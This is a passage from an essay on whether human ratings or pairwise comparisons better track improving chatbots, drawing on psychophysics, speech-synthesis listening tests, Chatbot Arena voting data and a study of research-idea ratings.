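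An applicant who wants the job will choose the flattering statement whether or not it describes her. So when something is at stake, we learn almost nothing from the pairs that could be most informative about the level. The alternative is to measure many traits. In Bürkner's simulations with up to 30 traits, tests without reversed statements came close to the accuracy of mixed ones in many conditions. One reason to expect this is that a person's average over 30 loosely related traits differs little from anyone else's, so discarding it loses less information.

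Neither solution is easy to apply to reward models. The Bradley–Terry model in effect gives every answer a loading of 1, and with equal loadings a pair gives no information about the average. A developer who assumed that average quality was about the same for every prompt would be assuming that no prompts are hard.

Still, a comparison that discards the level can also discard some exaggeration. According to the studies Bürkner reviews, forced-choice scores can rise less than ratings when people fake their answers, provided the designers match the statements carefully. With the newer models, the two formats also predict outcomes outside the test about equally well.

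### What badly calibrated scores still tell

The second argument for scores concerns scales that differ between raters in unknown ways. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that such scores can contain usable information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have thought.

Suppose two raters each score one of two items, A and B, and A is better. Rater 1 would give A a 2 and B a 1, while rater 2 would give A a 9 and B a 3. A coin toss decides who scores which item, and the developer sees only the two scores.

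- If rater 1 scores A and rater 2 scores B, the scores are 2 and 3, a gap of −1 in A's favour.
- If rater 2 scores A and rater 1 scores B, the scores are 9 and 1, a gap of +8 in A's favour.

A developer who always picks the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap is 1 when the higher score is misleading and 8 when it is correct, so trusting larger gaps more improves the odds. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* rises with the gap. One option is *w* = gap/(1 + gap). With a gap of 1, the rule picks the higher scorer 75% of the time, so it picks A, the better item, only 25% of the time. With a gap of 8, it picks A 94% of the time. On average, it is right just under 60% of the time.

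This is no accident of the numbers. If we add the two possible gaps and rearrange the scores by rater, we get

(2 − 3) + (9 − 1) = (2 − 1) + (9 − 3) = 7

The terms on the right are each rater's own preference for A over B. If both raters would score the better item higher, both terms are positive, however strange the scales are. The two possible gaps therefore add up to a positive number, so if one points the wrong way, the other points the right way and is larger in size. The rule therefore beats a coin toss for every such pair of scales, including scales an adversary chose to defeat it.

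No deterministic rule can provide that guarantee. Comparing the means or medians of many scores for each item doesn't provide it either, since one rater with an enormous bias can decide the mean. Wang and Shah instead apply their rule to one pair of raters at a time and take a majority vote. They also extend the result to raters who score two items each. The order of each rater's two scores then settles some comparisons, and the gap between them helps with neighbouring items that the orders leave unsettled. If every true ranking is equally likely, this method recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses the orders alone.

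But the advantage can be tiny. If rater 2 would instead give A a 93 and B a 90, the gaps are −88 and +92, and the rule is right 50.01% of the time. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the items' qualities lie between 0 and 1 and one rater always adds 1 point. There the rule makes about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it is still wrong roughly 45% of the time.

Supporters of comparisons have a simpler reply, which is to show one rater both items. Under Wang and Shah's own assumptions, either rater would then pick A every time. Their theorem gives a developer a reason not to reduce existing scores to rankings, but no reason to collect scores when raters could compare the items directly. Wang and Shah also limit their claims to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may not agree with their own rankings, and rankings are often easier and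 faster to give. Much chatbot rating is closer to these quick tasks than to peer review.

### Old outputs, new standards

The theorem might suit moving standards, because one rater at two dates is much like two raters with different scales. Suppose that in the first year a rater would give the old output A a 7 and the newer, better output C a 9. By the second year she has become stricter and would give them 4 and 6. If a coin flip decided which output she scored in the first year and which in the second, C's score minus A's would be either −1 or +5, and the rule would pick C 58% of the time.

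But C didn't exist in the first year. An improving system's better outputs always come later, so raters always judge them by the later standard. The developer therefore sees A's 7 and C's 6, never the other combination. With that gap of −1, the rule picks C only 25% of the time, much worse than a coin toss. When standards rise with quality, a rule that has a guaranteed advantage under random assignment can favour the older output without it.

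Re-rating the old outputs solves the problem. If the rater scores A again in the second year and gives it a 4, C's two-point lead is clear without the theorem. If several raters are available that year, the developer can randomly divide the old and new outputs among them, and the guarantee applies again. It would still fail if the raters disagreed about which output was better, because the proof requires every rater to put the outputs in the same order. A change in how much weight accuracy gets relative to style could cause such a disagreement.

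### Correcting the scores

Defenders of scores can also try to estimate a rater's standard and remove its effect from her scores. The simplest method is standardization, which replaces each score with its distance from the rater's own average, measured in her standard deviations. If a lenient rater averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, her 4.5 becomes +1. If a severe rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, her 3.5 also becomes +1.

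Normalizing each rater's scores works if raters differ only in how high they score and how widely they spread their scores, and if each has seen outputs of similar average quality and variety. Each rater must also give enough scores to estimate their average and spread, and conference reviewers often give too few. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

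Standardization has a worse defect when the system is improving. Suppose a rater gives three outputs 2, 3 and 4 in January. By December the system has improved, her standard hasn't moved, and she gives three new outputs 3, 4 and 5. If the developer standardizes each month separately, both sets become −1, 0 and +1, and the improvement disappears. Standardizing this way makes the average zero in every period, just as the average is always ten points per trait in the personality test. Standardizing all of the rater's scores together would keep the rise from January to December, but it would also keep any change in her standard. Comparisons do better here, because a rater who sees a January output beside a December one can say that the later one is better.

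To separate the two changes, we need something that stays the same while the standard moves. Survey researchers use short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), which introduced the method, begins with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which had very poor medical facilities, was among the states that reported the least illness. These reports alone would make the healthier state look sicker. Chatbot ratings could mislead in the same way if the people who use the best chatbots come to judge them most harshly.

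King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The respondents then used the same scale to rate five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. Since everyone read the same descriptions, systematic differences in these ratings had to come from the respondents.

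The simplest correction ignores the scores and records only where each person's self-rating falls among her ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions, from below the lowest to above the highest, counting ties. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The correction reversed that order, with 40% of the Chinese respondents rating their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

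With numerical scores and two vignettes, the correction is

*µ* = (*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁)

where *y* is the score to correct and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the same person's scores for the lower and higher vignette. Applied to chatbots, the vignettes could be two stored answers, one weak and one strong. Suppose a rater gives these a 2 and a 4 in the first year and scores a new output 3. The corrected value is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, halfway between them. The next year she gives the stored answers a 1 and a 3, and the latest output gets another 3. Its corrected value is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1, as good as the strong answer. The raw scores would have shown no progress at all.

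King and colleagues set out two assumptions behind this correction. The first is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. A rater would break it if she recognised the stored answers as an old system's work and made allowances for them. The second is that everyone perceives the vignettes the same way, apart from random error. Closer reading or changed priorities would break it over time. If the rater learns to spot an invented reference in the strong answer, its score falls, and every new output without that fault seems to have improved. The correction can remove recalibration, but it can also make a change in what the rater notices or values look like a change in the system.

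The anchors also become less useful as the system improves. Once the strong answer and the latest output both get a 5 out of 5, the formula gives them the same value, however much they differ in quality. If the rater becomes so strict that both stored answers get a 1, the formula divides by zero.

People who favour comparisons will point out that a score corrected in this way only shows where an output stands relative to two others, so the rater could just compare them directly. King and colleagues tried something similar by asking respondents to choose the vignette closest to their own situation. This worked less well than separate ratings, partly because people had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind. That is some support for scoring each item separately, but a rater comparing two answers has much less to remember.

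## The view that every score is already a comparison

On the third view, even an uncorrected score is only a comparison between an output and others the rater remembers. Scores and pairwise comparisons would then differ only in whether the rater can see the reference, and her standard would rise because her memory had come to include better outputs. Psychologists have developed several versions of this idea, and speech researchers have tested it on synthetic voices.

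### Judging against a remembered set

The psychologist Harry Helson called the remembered reference an adaptation level. In his theory, as Chen and colleagues describe it, this level pools the stimuli a person has experienced, and she judges new ones against it. Better experiences raise the level, so the same thing seems worse. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called the result a hedonic treadmill, because people's evaluations drift back towards where they were before things improved. Chen and colleagues point out that the pool covers a whole category. Someone could therefore come to think less of an unchanged chatbot because its competitors had improved.

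Suppose, for simplicity, that the adaptation level is the average quality of the outputs a rater has in mind. If their qualities are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average is 6, and an output of quality 6 seems ordinary. If the qualities are 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the average is 7.6, and the same output seems poor.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) also takes account of how the outputs are spread out. The rater's judgment, *J*, is a compromise between two quantities:

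*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

*R* is the output's position in the range, meaning its distance from the worst output divided by the distance from the worst to the best. *F* is its rank, expressed as the share of the other outputs that are worse. The weight *w*, 0.5 in this example, sets how much the range counts.

Among 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the output worth 6 has an *R* of (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. It beats two of the other four, so *F* is also 0.5, and so is *J*. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score is 1 + 4*J*, or 3.0. Among 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the same output has an *R* of (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.2 and an *F* of 1/4, so *J* falls to 0.225 and the score to 1.9.

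The score depends on how the outputs are spread as well as on their average. The set 2, 6, 10, 10 and 10 also averages 7.6, but its output worth 6 scores 2.5, because the one very bad output puts it halfway up the range. If raters judge this way, someone who remembers the chatbots of 2022 should be more lenient than a newcomer who never used one.

Parducci's formula gives a mechanism for recalibration, but the shift differs between outputs. Between the first set and the second, the output worth 6 loses 1.1 points, the output worth 8 loses 0.8, and the output worth 10 stays at 5.0, so a developer could not correct the scores by adding back a fixed amount for strictness. The order stays the same because a better output always has a higher position and a higher rank. Under this formula, a pairwise comparison is a score given with only one other output in mind. The worse output always scores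 1 and the better one 5, whether they are worth 2 and 3 or 9 and 10.

### Judging against the last item

In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) proposed that people judge each item against a much shorter-lived reference, the item just before it. They wanted to explain an old puzzle about absolute identification, a task in which people learn a number for each tone in a set and then give the number of each tone they hear. People easily tell two neighbouring tones apart when they hear only those two, but in a larger set they do about as well as someone who can identify only five pitches without error. For the saltiness of solutions, the limit is about three strengths. Spacing the items further apart hardly helps.

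In their relative-judgment model, the listener does not use any lasting memory of how high each tone is. She perceives how far the new tone is from the previous one, and adds this difference to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter has just told her:

answer = previous correct number + perceived difference in steps + noise

If the previous tone was number 4 and the new one sounds three steps higher, a listener answers 7. Traces of earlier differences distort her judgment of the new one, which explains why people's answers lean towards the preceding tone and away from tones further back.

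Stewart and colleagues cite an experiment that is hard to explain unless people judge sounds by comparison. Participants identified eight loudnesses, each played at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy also fell. If people judged loudness absolutely and the previous sound merely distracted them, accuracy should have risen. In another experiment, people misjudged whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before in only 1.2% of responses, so they seem to be far better at comparing tones than at identifying them.

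The model doesn't transfer neatly to chatbot ratings. Unlike the tones in these experiments, which differ in one respect, chatbot answers differ in many. Raters also don't usually learn the "correct" score after each verdict. Without that feedback, a rater would have to add each difference to her own previous score, and her errors could build up until her standard had changed a lot, even if the outputs were no better than before.

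Stewart and colleagues also concede that memory may reach further back than one item. In earlier experiments, researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, and people's judgments were still biased towards the previous day's scale. Some memory of absolute loudness had lasted at least a day. Critics later objected that people are more accurate after a very large jump between sounds, where the model seemed to predict more noise in their judgments. *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (Stewart, 2007) replied that the model did predict this effect but underestimated it, and that it fitted better if listeners sometimes used the item before last. Stewart accepted that letting listeners use any earlier item would in effect give them a long-term memory. Relative and absolute judgment could then be opposite ends of a continuum from very short to very long memory.

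Chen and colleagues found that seeing a strong model in one vote did not make Arena voters harsher in the next, so people who judge chatbots do not seem to base their standard mainly on what they saw last.

### The same voices, re-tested

Speech researchers usually ask listeners to rate recordings one at a time from 1 to 5 and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. Synthetic voices have improved quickly, as chatbots have, and researchers can reuse old recordings in a new test.

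Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems from more than a decade of research, including some human speech. They sorted the systems by score, kept roughly the top half, and had new listeners rate only those. They repeated this until 11 remained, five of which were human voices. The 200 new listeners were all native English speakers, and each took part in only one test.

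| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall in a system's score | Top-11 pairs that differed significantly (of 55) | Rank correlation of the top 11 with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | n/a | 2 | n/a |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

Listeners tended to use the whole scale whatever they heard, a habit that researchers call range-equalizing bias. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s. Scores fell furthest for the systems near the bottom of each group, by up to 1.28 points, and rose slightly for some of the best, roughly as Parducci's formula predicts. But part of the fall may be due to luck. A system that made the top group because its first listeners happened to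 be generous would tend to score lower in any second test.

The rank order of the top 11 systems also changed a good deal. A correlation of 1 would mean that they had kept their order, and 0 that the old order did not help predict the new one. But the original test had found a significant difference in only two of the 55 possible pairs, and both of those pairs kept their order. The reshuffling therefore mostly reflects how poorly the original scores distinguished the best systems, and is weak evidence that people's preferences reverse when systems are rated alongside different ones. Cooper and Yamagishi describe pairwise comparison as an extreme case of this narrowing, as Parducci's formula also implies, but they left testing it for later.

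Cooper and Yamagishi end with the published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser from Google. Its developers reported 4.53 in 2018, close to the score for human speech. Another team reported 4.20 in 2020, and a third reported 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing these figures directly is "not at all valid", because the listeners, sentences, training data and even the steps of the rating scale differed. They suggest only that researchers may have unintentionally narrowed the range of quality in their tests by testing Tacotron 2 alongside ever better systems.

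A re-run of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, an evaluation of speech synthesisers, allows a cleaner comparison. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the best representative of each older technology in that challenge alongside four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, these systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Parducci's formula can explain this too, since better systems widen the range and bring the older systems' scores closer together.

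But nine years had passed, so listeners' expectations may also have risen. Le Maguer and colleagues then ran four experiments based on the same challenge. The presence of both better and worse systems affected scores, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of the researchers work. The choice of other systems in a test therefore affects a system's score by itself, but this doesn't tell us how much of the lost point it accounts for.

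### When listeners can hear the reference

If hidden and visible references affect scores in the same way, supplying a visible one should steady the scores. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) tested a format of this kind on codecs, programs that compress speech. In the standard MUSHRA test, listeners score several systems side by side from 0 to 100, along with a clean recording and a deliberately poor one, the anchor. Lechler and Balić had listeners score one codec at a time, always with the same clean recording and anchor. They recommend the format partly because ordinary ratings are "not truly absolute" and because listeners' idea of "excellent" changes as they hear better systems.

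On four high-quality codecs, the new format came closer to the side-by-side results than ordinary five-point ratings did. In one round, the ordinary ratings could not separate neighbouring codecs. But when Lechler and Balić replaced the anchor with a better one, the codecs' scores fell, and two codecs swapped ranks in the one-at-a-time test but not in the side-by-side test. They suspect that the poorer anchor's particular distortions were responsible, but they can't fully explain the result because the ordinary ratings had shown the same odd order.

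Raters who are given a visible reference still compare each sample with the others in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier MUSHRA experiment in which the anchors stayed the same but scores still changed with the share of good and bad samples.

Listeners also differ in ways that no choice of samples would remove. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *MOS-Bias* that men give speech recordings higher scores than women do. The gap is widest for poor recordings and narrows as quality improves, so simple calibration does not remove it. This finding doesn't establish whether men and women remember different voices or dislike different faults. Only the first explanation would support the view that scores are comparisons.

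### Praise for a dog that used to be worse

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found a similar effect among people training an agent. They asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each worker learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and all saw examples. After each step the dog took, the worker moved a slider between punishments at −50 and treats at 50.

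For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but makes a detour. People whose dog had been bad mildly praised the first step of that detour as an improvement, giving it an average of +9.8. The others criticized it, with averages of −18.3 from people whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from people whose dog had been good.

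Each group was made up of different people, so the experiment did not show anyone changing their mind. The "good" and "alright" groups did not differ significantly. If people had simply compared the step with the dog's usual behaviour, the owners of good dogs should have been the harshest, since only their dogs had got worse.

MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless propose a simple formula for such feedback: the value of the action minus the value of what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 3 and 6. While the agent nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one gets about +2 and the best gets about +5. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, the middle one gets about −3 and the best gets about 0.

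A learning program that wrongly treats this kind of feedback as an absolute value can unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot and TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as an estimate of an action's value. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for doing so, it drove forward. That single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the program had lowered its estimate for staying still until moving forward had the higher estimate. Their own method avoids this problem because it treats any positive feedback as a reason to do more of the same.

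Unlike a rater, however, a trainer wants to encourage progress, so she may reward a step that she knows is clumsy. Her feedback can depend on the agent's past behaviour even if her sense of quality does not. A rater who follows a written scale is supposed to report only quality, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ratings than the speech tests are.

### How much of a score is relative?

Even in Cooper and Yamagishi's smallest test, listeners chose high scores more often than low ones, although they had heard no poor system for contrast. The researchers take this skew as a sign that people keep some sense of absolute quality, and do not conclude that scores are purely relative.

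The skew alone doesn't prove it, because good recordings may have outnumbered weaker ones. A rater who judged purely by position in the range and heard outputs worth 5, 9, 9, 10 and 10 would give an average score of 3.9, well above the middle of the scale, without any sense of level.

The size of the falls is better evidence. Cooper and Yamagishi found almost no trend in the largest falls as the tests narrowed. A system could lose about a point whether the test contained 93 systems or 11. If listeners had judged only by the recordings in the test, the largest falls should have grown. Each cut removed the lower-scoring half, so the weakest remaining system started from a higher score each time and would have had to fall further to end up about equally low. The result fits listeners who adjust to the test but also bring some sense of absolute quality to it.

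Someone who thinks every score is a comparison can answer that the listeners were comparing the recordings with the human speech they had heard all their lives. This is reasonable, but it makes the view almost impossible to refute, since any sense of level could count as a comparison with something remembered. Anyone who gives this answer also has to accept a practical difference between the formats. One new recording won't much change a reference built up over many years, whereas the reference in a pairwise comparison changes as soon as the developer swaps the other output. Chatbot raters may have a less settled reference than speech listeners, because chatbot output has no equivalent of the human voice, which everyone has known since childhood.

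A rater can also judge a reply against what she knows or wants, rather than against other replies she remembers. If she knows that a particular stain needs cold water, she can fault a reply that leaves this out, even if she has never read another reply about stains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) treats feedback as a judgment of recent behaviour relative to the behaviour the trainer wants, which may stay the same as the agent improves. Judgments of factual accuracy may therefore be more stable than judgments of style, for which a rater has little basis except other replies.

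Even if every score were a comparison, it would still matter who chose the reference. When two raters each give a reply a 3, the developer doesn't know what either of them compared it with, and neither rater could give a full list. With a pairwise verdict, both outputs are on record. A score has an advantage too, since it places the reply among everything the rater remembers rather than only above or below one other reply.

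Comparisons between two items can also depend on what else a rater has seen. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, researchers asked people how similar various colours looked, without asking them to name or score any. People judged the similarities differently when 90% of the colours came from one category than when the categories were evenly mixed. Judging similarity is not the same as choosing the better of two answers, but the result gives some reason to think that what a rater has seen before affects her comparisons as well as her scores.

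## Do comparative verdicts hold still when standards rise?

If past experience can affect comparisons as well as scores, the case for comparisons depends on which moves more in practice. Testing this would require people to judge the same systems in both formats over a long period, without knowing which system they were judging. Voters on Chatbot Arena took part in an unplanned version of nearly this test, because they could either pick the better of two anonymous answers or reject both.

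### A year of votes on unchanged models

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and keeps anonymous until she votes. She can continue the conversation before clicking one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. Choosing a winner is a pairwise comparison, but "both are bad" is an absolute verdict because it means neither answer met her standard.

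Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes in which both models were fixed, meaning either a dated version that the vendor publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or a model whose weights anyone can download. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because a company could substitute a newer model under the same name.

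Chen and colleagues then used a regression that gives each of the 2,231 pairs of models its own baseline, so only changes within a pair affect the trend. The overall share of rejections can hide these changes when the mix of pairs shifts. Suppose voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair and 10% of the time for a strong pair, and both figures later rise by 6 percentage points. If the weak pair gets three-quarters of the votes at first and the strong pair gets three-quarters later, the overall share falls from 25% to 21%, even though voters have become harsher towards both pairs. Something similar happened on Arena, where better models kept the overall share roughly level.

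Within pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The standard error was 0.18, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the share in August 2024 was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level. A steady rise of 1.71 points a month would have produced a larger increase, so the exact pace depends on how the months are weighted.

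Half of the votes went to pairs that people judged over a span of about two months or less, so the long-term trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the rise is visible in them without a regression. The share of "both are bad" votes went up in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with an average of 5.3 months between the early and late votes.

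### Which answer won

If voters' standards had risen and nothing else had changed, voters should have kept preferring the same answers, because a shift that applies equally to both answers cancels out of a comparison. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave each model a single Bradley–Terry rating for the whole period and looked at how often the higher-rated model won when a voter picked a winner.

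On average it won about two-thirds of the time. Over seven and a half months in 2024, its share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The 95% interval for the total change is −1.9 to +1.9 points. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by about 14 points.

Odds are fairer to compare because the two shares start from different levels. If the 14-point rise was centred on the year's average of 17%, rejections went from about 10% of votes to about 24%, and the odds of a rejection nearly tripled. Even at the ends of the 95% interval, the odds that the stronger model won changed by no more than about 9% in either direction.

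The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same, so the typical change was from preferring one option to rejecting both.

### Prompts, serving and the website

Other things could have changed besides voters' standards. People may have asked harder questions, companies may have run the same models differently, or a page redesign may have made voters more likely to click the fourth button. Chen and colleagues repeated their estimate on subsets of the votes that reduce each of these problems, and on votes from the same people.

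| Votes compared | Change in "both are bad" per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | +1.71 | 0.18 |
| January to August 2024 only | +1.91 | 0.23 |
| Easy English prompts, single question | +1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | +1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with stable answer length | +1.16 | 0.16 |
| Only between consecutive changes to the page | +1.03 | 0.31 |
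| Same voter over time | +1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 | 0.68 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | +1.25 | 0.13 |

They measured difficulty with labels from a language model that had checked every prompt for seven features, such as complexity and technical accuracy. The same model applied the same criteria throughout, so a label means the same thing for prompts from 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for these labels, the language of the prompt, and whether it involved code or mathematics lowered the trend only to 1.63 points. The ideal test would use identical prompts at different dates, but the public log contains no text. It does flag some prompts that recur often, and for these the trend was 1.61 points, but the standard error of 0.96 is too large to support a firm conclusion.

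A company can change a model's hidden instructions or cap the length of its answers without changing its weights. Such changes would often affect answer length, so Chen and colleagues tracked it for each model. The answers of gpt-4-0613 hardly changed in length, while those of gpt-4-0125-preview got about 4% shorter each month, so a fixed version does not guarantee constant output. The rise was smaller among models with stable answer lengths, but still clear. This check would not detect a change that made answers worse without making them longer or shorter.

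The public history of the website's code records 56 changes to the voting page, 11 of them large. The share of rejections shifted by an average of 1.6 percentage points, up or down, at the large changes, and by the same amount at 36 other dates when nothing major had changed.

None of these explanations accounts for the rise. But the estimate ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month across 28 versions of the analysis, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Most of the rise was common to the different models, so it may be possible to correct for it.

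### The same voters and new ones

The harsher verdicts came from both returning voters and new ones. Among the 24,508 voters whose votes in the log span at least a month, a given voter's likelihood of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart also became harsher. A changing pool of voters could not produce either result.

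On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject the same pair than people who arrived in May 2023. They could hardly have learned this strictness on Arena, so they probably developed it by using chatbots elsewhere.

However, Arena identified voters by their network address, so an office or a family might count as one voter, and a regular who moved house might count as a newcomer. The two results are therefore less separate than they look, although mixed-up identities alone seem unlikely to make verdicts on the same models steadily harsher.

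The higher standard also seems to build up slowly, because a strong model in one vote did not make the next verdict harsher. For every extra 100 rating points in the earlier vote, the chance of a rejection in the next fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. New top models had no consistent effect either. The rejection rate fell by 1.3 percentage points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 when GPT-4o appeared that May.

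A slow rise fits Helson's adaptation level, as Chen and colleagues argue. But the average rating of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily, such as voters' experience in finding a chatbot's weaknesses, would fit the data about equally well.

### Weak points in the Arena evidence

Comparative verdicts shifted in 2023 but held steady in 2024. The stronger model's share of wins fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level in the first months of the data, and from December 2023 onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. By that December, the share of "both are bad" verdicts had risen by 6.5 points, so over the first seven months the comparative verdict moved almost as far as the absolute one.

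Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the early ones cover few models. Chen and colleagues measure every later month against May 2023, so an unusually high figure for that month would make all the others look low. These are good reasons not to make much of the fall, but the small number of 2023 votes also means that the evidence for steady comparisons comes almost entirely from 2024.

A voter who rejects both answers doesn't say which was less bad, so her comparison drops out of the count. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 votes named a winner in January and 560 did in August, and that the stronger model won 66.5% of them both times. If nobody's preferences changed, voters must have preferred the stronger model in about 93 of the 140 lost comparisons, the same share as in the rest.

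The lost comparisons may instead have been toss-ups between two poor answers, split 70 to 70. If so, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes should have risen to 70.6%, and an unchanged share of 66.5% would hide a fall of about four points in how often voters preferred the stronger model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the share is a fair test only if the lost comparisons resemble those that remain. They recommend that platforms ask for both a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability every time, which would solve the problem.

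The average over all pairs can also hide changes in how much weight voters give to different qualities. For example, the stronger model might win 66% of the time in each of two pairs, writing longer answers than its rival in the first and shorter ones in the second. If voters come to like long answers less, its win rate might fall to 60% in the first pair and rise to 72% in the second, leaving the average at 66%. The log records the length of every answer, so researchers could at least check whether longer answers win more or less often over time.

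We also can't tell from the votes whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely. In the earlier illustration of Thurstone's law, a more attentive rater picked the better output more often, so if voters in general had read more closely, the stronger model's share should have risen. It stayed flat, which slightly favours a higher threshold. But voters who learned to spot more faults in both answers equally would produce the same pattern.

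Finally, the data end in August 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. The rise can't have continued at the same pace indefinitely, since another 28 months of it would add 48 points. Comparisons may also have become less steady. When both answers are correct and complete, the choice between them depends more on taste, and comparisons don't cancel out changes in taste.

### The same research idea, three weeks apart

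The Duke University study by Zhang and colleagues examines raters' priorities more directly, because its 63 researchers scored each criterion separately. They completed two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper close to the researcher's field. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would be repeated. All the ideas followed the same template to make the human one hard to recognise.

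Individual scores for the unchanged idea varied a good deal. The test-retest reliability of the overall mark was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same mark twice and 0 that the first mark did not help predict the second. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's mark out of ten would have to change by more than 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that her opinion had really changed.

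The unchanged idea's mark rose by 0.44 points on average. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may have been due to chance. It was statistically significant under some methods of removing outliers but not others.

Even an uncertain shift of this size matters when the apparent progress is small. Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second survey. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, which a developer might well have reported as an improvement. But when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the unchanged idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points.

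However, the interval around that corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a real gain of 0.29. Subtracting one noisy pair of marks per person adds noise to the result. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas were the same in both surveys, which limited how much the second batch could improve. Among the ideas that differed, a gain of 0.57 points shrank to 0.12. The study gives a good reason to distrust small gains between two rounds of scoring, but it doesn't prove that the tuning failed.

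The shift was also in the opposite direction from Arena's. If anything, the researchers became more lenient. They rated the human-written idea well above the AI ideas, so reading a batch of weaker ideas may have lowered their expectations, just as better chatbots may have raised those of Arena's voters. Zhang and colleagues consider such an effect possible but could not isolate it. Familiarity with the survey doesn't seem to explain much of the shift. When a separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, their marks rose by only 0.13 points, well within chance.

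The weights on the eight criteria were steadier, and Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of them. But the smallest *p*-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.071, not far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a study of 63 people could easily miss moderate changes. Three weeks is also a short time for priorities to change. The participants never chose between two ideas, so the study is only indirect evidence that their choices would have stayed the same.

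### Do preferences themselves change?

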